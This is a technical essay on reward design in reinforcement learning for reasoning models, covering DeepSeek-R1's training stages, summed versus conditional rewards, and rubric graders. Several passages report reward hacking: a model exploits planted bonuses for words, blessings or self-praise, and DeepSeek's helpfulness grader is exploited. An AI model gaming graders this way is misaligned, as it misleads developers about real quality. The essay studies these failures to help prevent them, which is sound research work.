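An 8-billion-parameter language model judged each reasoning trace three times, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand. The judge is a reasoning model, so it may be more likely to accept traces that resemble its own. As evidence that doesn't depend on the judge, Wen and colleagues fine-tuned fresh copies of the base model on traces from different stages of the training. Copies trained on later traces performed better, and a copy trained on the final traces nearly matched the fully trained model's accuracy.

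### How reasoning can improve while readability falls

The judge's instructions cover missing steps and errors in calculation, logic and concepts, but not whether a person could follow the trace. A trace can contain every necessary step and still be full of foreign words or stray code, as some of the deliberately produced gibberish was. Fine-tuning a model on such traces shows that they are useful to a model, but doesn't show that they are readable.

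The same algebra applies to readability if we replace correct and flawed reasoning with clear and garbled writing. Suppose training starts with equal numbers of four kinds of trace, and the garbled traces reach the right answer slightly more often.

| Trace | Right answers | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning, clear | 88% | +0.57 |
| Correct reasoning, garbled | 92% | +0.65 |
| Flawed reasoning, clear | 28% | −0.65 |
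| Flawed reasoning, garbled | 32% | −0.57 |

Reasoning improves quickly because correct reasoning has an average advantage of +0.61, compared with −0.61 for flawed reasoning. Readability slowly declines in the same run because the average advantage is +0.04 for garbled writing and −0.04 for clear writing. Whether outcome reward protects a quality therefore depends on how that quality relates to accuracy in the model's own outputs.

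Wen and colleagues suspect that R1-Zero's poor readability and language mixing arose where their logic prior failed and training reinforced flawed reasoning. That may have happened on some questions, but the prior doesn't have to fail for readability to fall. In the example, readability falls even though correct reasoning reaches the right answer far more often than flawed reasoning does.

Their own training run also shows where outcome reward stops improving reasoning. After 400 steps, the model answered most of its training questions correctly almost every time, so those questions no longer provided a signal. On the median such question, the judge accepted the reasoning in only about 70% of the correct answers. More training on the same questions with the same reward could not directly correct the reasoning that the judge rejected.

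## Restoring several qualities at once

A developer preparing a reasoning model for release has to protect several qualities at once, and repairing one can damage another. DeepSeek-R1 is a useful case because DeepSeek published the model's scores after each stage of training.

### The four stages of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek called the intermediate models Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3.

1. Fine-tuning on cold-start data, made from R1-Zero's filtered solutions, produced Dev1. Annotators rewrote some of the traces in a conversational, first-person style, and a language model then rewrote the rest to match.
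2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems produced Dev2. The reward combined checked answers with the language-consistency term.
3. Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples produced Dev3. About 600,000 were correct and readable solutions sampled after the second stage. The rest covered writing, factual questions, translation and software engineering.
4. Reinforcement learning with mixed rewards produced R1. This took 1,700 steps. Programs graded the reasoning problems, and in the last 400 steps learned graders also scored general prompts for helpfulness or safety.

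In the third stage, DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base again instead of continuing from Dev2. Dev3 therefore learned from Dev2's solutions but did not start from its parameters, so any undesirable behavior in Dev2 could reach Dev3 only through solutions that passed the filters.

*DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the first-person style may make users trust the model more than they should. The style comes mostly from DeepSeek's editing, so it makes a trace more pleasant to read without making it a more accurate account of how the model reached its answer.

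### Reading the stage scores

In the table below, ArenaHard, like AlpacaEval 2.0, uses a language model to judge open-ended answers. CNMO 2024 is a Chinese mathematics competition, and Codeforces is a site for programming contests.

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
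| ArenaHard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |

In this table, only the steps from Dev1 to Dev2 and from Dev3 to R1 follow one model through training. R1-Zero, Dev1 and Dev3 each started separately from V3-Base. The difference on AIME between R1-Zero's 77.9% and Dev1's 59.0% is therefore a gap between two models, not a decline in R1-Zero. V3-Base had scored only 15.6%, so the cold-start examples seem to have raised its accuracy by about 43 points. DeepSeek attributes Dev1's lower score relative to R1-Zero to the small size of the cold-start set.

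Most of R1's improvement over R1-Zero in instruction following came from teaching it to follow instructions, which DeepSeek had never done with R1-Zero. About a third of the rise to 83.3 made up for the 12 points that R1-Zero had lost in its own training. The first round of reinforcement learning left the score almost unchanged, at 72.0, so rewarding correct answers did not undo what the cold-start examples had taught. R1 still finished slightly below DeepSeek-V3.

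General writing improved most in the last stage, when AlpacaEval rose by 25.5 points and ArenaHard by 16.7. These gains may partly reflect the choice of test. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness grader on pairs of answers that DeepSeek-V3 had compared using ArenaHard's prompt format, so the reward resembled ArenaHard's scoring. Human votes provide some independent support. In January 2025, R1 tied for first with o1 and a Gemini model in the style-adjusted ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous answers.

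R1 scored lower than R1-Zero on two tests, by 4.3 points on GPQA Diamond and 9.3 points on CNMO 2024. Making its reasoning readable may have reduced its accuracy, but there are other possible causes, such as a lower limit on output length. R1-Zero's performance jumped when DeepSeek raised its limit to 65,536 tokens late in training, whereas the limit stayed at 32,768 during R1's first round of reinforcement learning. R1 also scored slightly higher than R1-Zero on AIME and much higher on Codeforces, so the pipeline did not weaken reasoning on every test. DeepSeek reports no ablation that removes a whole stage, so the cause of the two losses remains uncertain.

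The table also doesn't measure most of the qualities discussed so far, including whether people can follow R1's traces, whether its code is easy to maintain, and whether it abstains when it should.

### Instructions that get lost in long reasoning

IF-Eval consists of general requests. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu et al., 2025) instead tests whether models follow instructions while solving mathematics problems. Its benchmark, MathIF, adds one to three requirements, such as a word limit, a ban on commas or a fixed closing phrase, to each of 420 problems. A program checks each requirement. The best of 23 reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, met all the requirements on only 50.7% of problems.

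The researchers also trained four base models in several ways, which allows a proper before-and-after comparison. The effect was largest for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | All requirements met | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| fine-tuning on another model's reasoning traces | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| the same fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 32.8% |
| reinforcement learning only | 10.5% | 28.4% |
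| reinforcement learning only, with a format reward | 14.5% | 24.8% |

Fine-tuning did more harm than reinforcement learning here, whereas the cold-start examples greatly improved R1's instruction following. The two studies used different tests and different training examples. DeepSeek edited its examples for users, while Fu and colleagues kept any correct trace of up to 8,192 tokens. For the other three models, no method lowered compliance by more than about 2 points (nine problems), so chance could explain those results.

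The format reward gave 0.1 for using the markers that separate reasoning from the answer. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it recovered 4 points of compliance but lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. It didn't help the two models that specialise in mathematics, perhaps because it doesn't score whether a response meets the requirements themselves.

Long reasoning seems to be part of the problem. Fu and colleagues gave a small R1-distilled model further reinforcement learning with different length limits. Compliance rose from 17.1% to 19.1% with a limit of 1,000 tokens and fell to 14.3% with a limit of 8,000. Accuracy moved in the opposite direction, ending at 28.7% with the short limit and 39.8% with the long one. Repeating the requirements at the end of the reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's compliance from 43.8% to 59.3% but lowered its accuracy from 70.0% to 63.8%.

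Models are even worse at following instructions about the reasoning itself, such as which language to use or how long to think. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested open models including R1, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, and even the best followed such instructions in fewer than 25% of reasoning traces.

### Adding rewards together

A program can check a word limit, so a developer could reward compliance directly. According to *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), developers usually add a second reward to the first and apply GRPO to the total. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and every answer, correct or not, also earns 1.5 times a clarity score between 0 and 1. The table compares this sum with a conditional reward, which counts clarity only if the answer is correct.

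| Output | Clarity | Sum | Advantage | Conditional | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, clear | 0.9 | 2.35 | +1.41 | 2.35 | +1.52 |
| Correct, garbled | 0.1 | 1.15 | −0.13 | 1.15 | +0.28 |
| Wrong, clear | 0.9 | 1.35 | +0.13 | 0 | −0.90 |
| Wrong, garbled | 0.1 | 0.15 | −1.41 | 0 | −0.90 |

Training on the summed reward reinforces a clear wrong answer and suppresses a garbled correct one. The conditional reward instead gives both the clear and the garbled correct answers positive advantages, with a larger advantage for the clear one.

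Lowering the clarity weight from 1.5 to 0.1 would fix the order in this group. It wouldn't help on a question where all four answers are wrong, because only clarity varies there and GRPO rescales differences in reward, however small. Two clear wrong answers would get advantages of +1 and two garbled ones −1 at any positive weight. On problems that are too hard for the model, a summed reward therefore trains it only to present wrong answers well.

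Liu and colleagues, mostly at NVIDIA, describe another weakness of weighting rewards. If one reward is much easier to earn than the other, the model often concentrates on the easy one regardless of the weights. They found that making the easier reward conditional on the harder one worked better than giving the harder one a larger weight. With that condition in place, adjusting the weights also had more of the intended effect.

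They also point out that summing rewards can hide differences between outputs. If one of two outputs earns nothing, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it earned one reward or both. Their method, GDPO, calculates an advantage for each reward separately and then adds them, so earning both rewards counts twice as much as earning one. With rewards for accuracy and short answers, GDPO improved AIME accuracy over GRPO by up to 6.3% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.3% for a 4-billion-parameter one, while keeping more answers short.

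### Rewarding quality only when the answer is correct

A conditional reward doesn't fully protect accuracy. Suppose the weight on clarity is 0.5, and a model writing in a garbled style, with a clarity of 0.1, is correct 60% of the time. A summed reward would favour switching to a style with a clarity of 0.9 even if accuracy fell to just above 20%. The conditional reward would favour the switch only if accuracy stayed above about 43%. This is a much better limit, but a developer who wants to keep the full 60% still needs a small weight.

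The condition also removes any reward for clarity on questions that the model can't solve. Jose found that traces were least legible on hard questions, so the reward may be most needed there.

Published comparisons mostly favour conditional rewards. *SAIL-RL* (2025), a study of models that accept images, scored the answer, the reasoning and the decision whether to reason at length. Multiplying the three scores gave better results than averaging them, including a gain of 3.3 points on a test of visual mathematics. This suggests that multiplying the scores improves accuracy, but doesn't show whether people found the reasoning easier to follow.

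When correctness is either 0 or 1, multiplying the extra reward by it is equivalent to giving that reward only for correct answers, as *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) shows. The two methods differ when the main reward can take values in between. In that paper's experiments, rewarding brevity only above a fixed score led to lower task rewards and overly short answers, while multiplication avoided both problems. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of post-training, also recommends a gradual version. It multiplies the extra rewards by f/(1 + e^(−f)), where f measures from 0 to 1 how well the answer matches the reference. This gives them a weight of 0 at f = 0, about 0.31 at f = 0.5 and 0.73 at f = 1.

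The conditional reward in *StructReward* (2026) gives most of the credit to the reasoning, but only when the answer is correct. A wrong answer earns at most 0.10, for correct format, however good its steps are. A correct answer in that format earns 0.35, or up to about 1.21 if its steps also match a reference solution. A correct solution that uses a different method from the reference may therefore earn less than a third of the maximum. If the other solutions in its group follow the reference, GRPO would make it less likely.

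In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) train a second model, a discriminator, to tell human-written solutions from the first model's, so they don't have to define good style themselves. The reward for a correct solution is the discriminator's estimated probability that a human wrote it, and a wrong solution gets 0. The discriminator keeps training alongside the first model, so a trick that fools it may not work for long. Kirchner and colleagues retrained their verifier for the same reason.

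Their main test was fixing bugs in Python programs written for competitions. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and told it not to rewrite everything from scratch, but after training for correctness alone, it did so anyway. With the combined reward, accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, about the same as with correctness alone, and the edits were close in size to those of human programmers. Training only to imitate humans produced small edits that didn't reliably fix the bugs.

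This is a reward ablation on edit size, which matters to maintainers because they have to review every changed line. The studies of maintainability described earlier included no reward ablations. Edit size is only a small part of maintainability, though, and a small patch can still be poor.

Another experiment used a number puzzle with a deliberately flawed checker. Training on the checker alone led to reward hacking. With the discriminator, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60% with very little hacking. The method needs human examples of whatever the developer wants to preserve. Human bug fixes are plentiful, but the bug-fix dataset contained no human reasoning traces, so the discriminator judged only the finished code and did nothing to keep the model's reasoning readable.

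### Learned graders can be hacked

Programs can't directly score helpfulness or clarity, so rewards for these qualities usually depend on a learned grader. Training still doesn't reward qualities the grader doesn't measure, and it now also rewards anything that raises the grader's score without improving the answer.

To train its helpfulness grader, DeepSeek collected 66,000 pairs of answers and had DeepSeek-V3 compare each pair four times, with the order shuffled. It kept only pairs with a clear winner and made sure that winning and losing answers were similar in length overall. The grader scored only the final answer, which avoided rewarding reasoning traces for looking helpful but also meant that clear traces earned no reward.

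The model still exploited the grader. As training went on, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell. DeepSeek attributes this to reward hacking and says that more steps with this kind of reward may cause it, so it used preference rewards only in the last 400 steps of R1's training. The fall on Codeforces doesn't prove that the model's general answers became less helpful, since its programming skill could have drifted while the reward was for something else. Limiting the steps seems to have worked, because R1's Codeforces rating rose by 283 points in the final stage, but it reduced the model's exposure to the grader's flaws without correcting them.

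In most training runs, nobody knows an answer's true quality, so it is hard to tell reward hacking from improvement. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by planting flaws in the reward. One language model graded each response normally, and a second added 0.5 if the response contained a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing or self-praise. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on the total and tracked the normal score separately.

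Hacking appeared in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. The total reward kept climbing while the normal score levelled off or fell. The table shows how models trained on medical questions did afterwards.

| Training reward | HealthBench (medical) | ArenaHard (general) |
|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | 42.8 | 10.3 |
| normal grader | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| with a bonus for certain words | 44.4 | 10.5 |
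| with a bonus for blessings | 43.2 | 10.7 |
| with a bonus for self-praise | 36.1 | 8.5 |

The bonuses for words and blessings removed much of the gain on medical questions but hardly changed ArenaHard scores. Wang and colleagues suspect that ArenaHard's judge also rewards some of the same features. A developer who checks for hacking with another language model may therefore miss it.

The model found a flaw sooner if the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good responses. In training on general instructions, it began exploiting favoured words at step 116, a favoured format at step 301 and self-praise at step 478. Early in training, favoured words were the most strongly associated with success and self-praise the least. Reinforcing good responses had presumably made the favoured words in them more common before the model gained much from the bonus. A bonus of 0.5 is large, and real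 flaws are probably subtler and more mixed together, which would make them harder to detect.

### Rubric rewards

A rubric spells out what the grader should look for. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, based on a reference answer, and to label each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. During training, another model either checked the criteria one by one or read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10.

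One example is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The essential criteria are using the right formula and recommending about 150 mEq. Other criteria include explaining why the first dose is only partial, showing the calculation and warning against overcorrection.

If a model checks the criteria one by one, the reward is the weighted share that the response meets. Each essential criterion has a weight of 1, each important one 0.7, each optional one 0.3 and each pitfall 0.9, and the weights of all the criteria for this question add up to 5.3. A response that meets every criterion except recommending the correct dose earns 4.3/5.3, or 0.81, while one that meets only the dose criterion earns 0.19. This weighting has the same weakness as adding clarity to correctness. Counting the other criteria only when the dose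 is correct would fix it.

The single overall score worked best in their experiments, which trained Qwen2.5-7B. Compared with a grader that had no rubric, it improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA Diamond, in relative terms. A further experiment separates the sources of the gain on HealthBench:

| Grader's information | Score |
|---|---|
| question and response only | 23.9% |
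| plus a reference answer | 31.7% |
| rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Of the 12-point difference between the first and fourth rows, 7.8 points come from giving the grader a reference answer and 4.2 from turning that answer into a rubric. GPT-4o-mini graded the responses in both training and the main HealthBench test, so some of the improvement there may come from learning what that grader rewards. The gain on GPQA Diamond is smaller but more convincing, because its questions are multiple-choice.

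Gunjal and colleagues also tried one fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, for every question. It did worse than the tailored rubrics because it left out what each question required. Rubrics for unrewarded qualities could have the same problem, since "the reasoning is easy to follow" and "the code is well organised" are also general criteria. A useful rubric for code might instead require that a particular function keep raising an error when given an unknown country.

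A grader can still make mistakes when it applies a rubric, so *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains the grader before using it. Several leading models apply each rubric, and the grader earns reward for matching their median verdict on each criterion. This should reduce random errors but would preserve a bias that most of those models share. The reward covers only the fields that a program can check, so the grader's written reasoning is exposed to the same risks as any other trace trained with outcome-only reward.

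### Separate prompts and current practice

In R1's last stage, DeepSeek used program checks on some prompts and learned graders on others. GRPO scores each answer relative to others for the same question, so an essay is never compared with a solution to a mathematics problem. The balance between the two types of reward therefore depends mainly on how many prompts of each type the developer includes.

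The drawback is that no reward covers how clearly a mathematical solution is presented or how well a program is organised, so these improve only if habits learned on general prompts carry over. DeepSeek partly addressed this by adding the language-consistency reward to both reasoning and general prompts.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a newer version of this arrangement that uses rubrics for open-ended questions and verifiable rewards for problems with definite answers. In a study it cites, combining the two did better than using either alone. The survey also describes rubrics that penalise spurious steps in mathematical reasoning, which a check of only the final answer would miss.

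According to Liu and colleagues, adding rewards together was still the default in early 2026, and making one reward conditional on another was a more recent response to reward hacking. They also report that DeepSeek-V3.2 no longer divides by the standard deviation. Dropping that division would stop GRPO from enlarging small differences in style when every answer is wrong, but the more polished wrong answer would still get a higher summed reward. In Liu and colleagues' own tool-use test, dropping the division did not solve the problem of multiple rewards. The model learned to make correct calls but did not reliably learn the required format.
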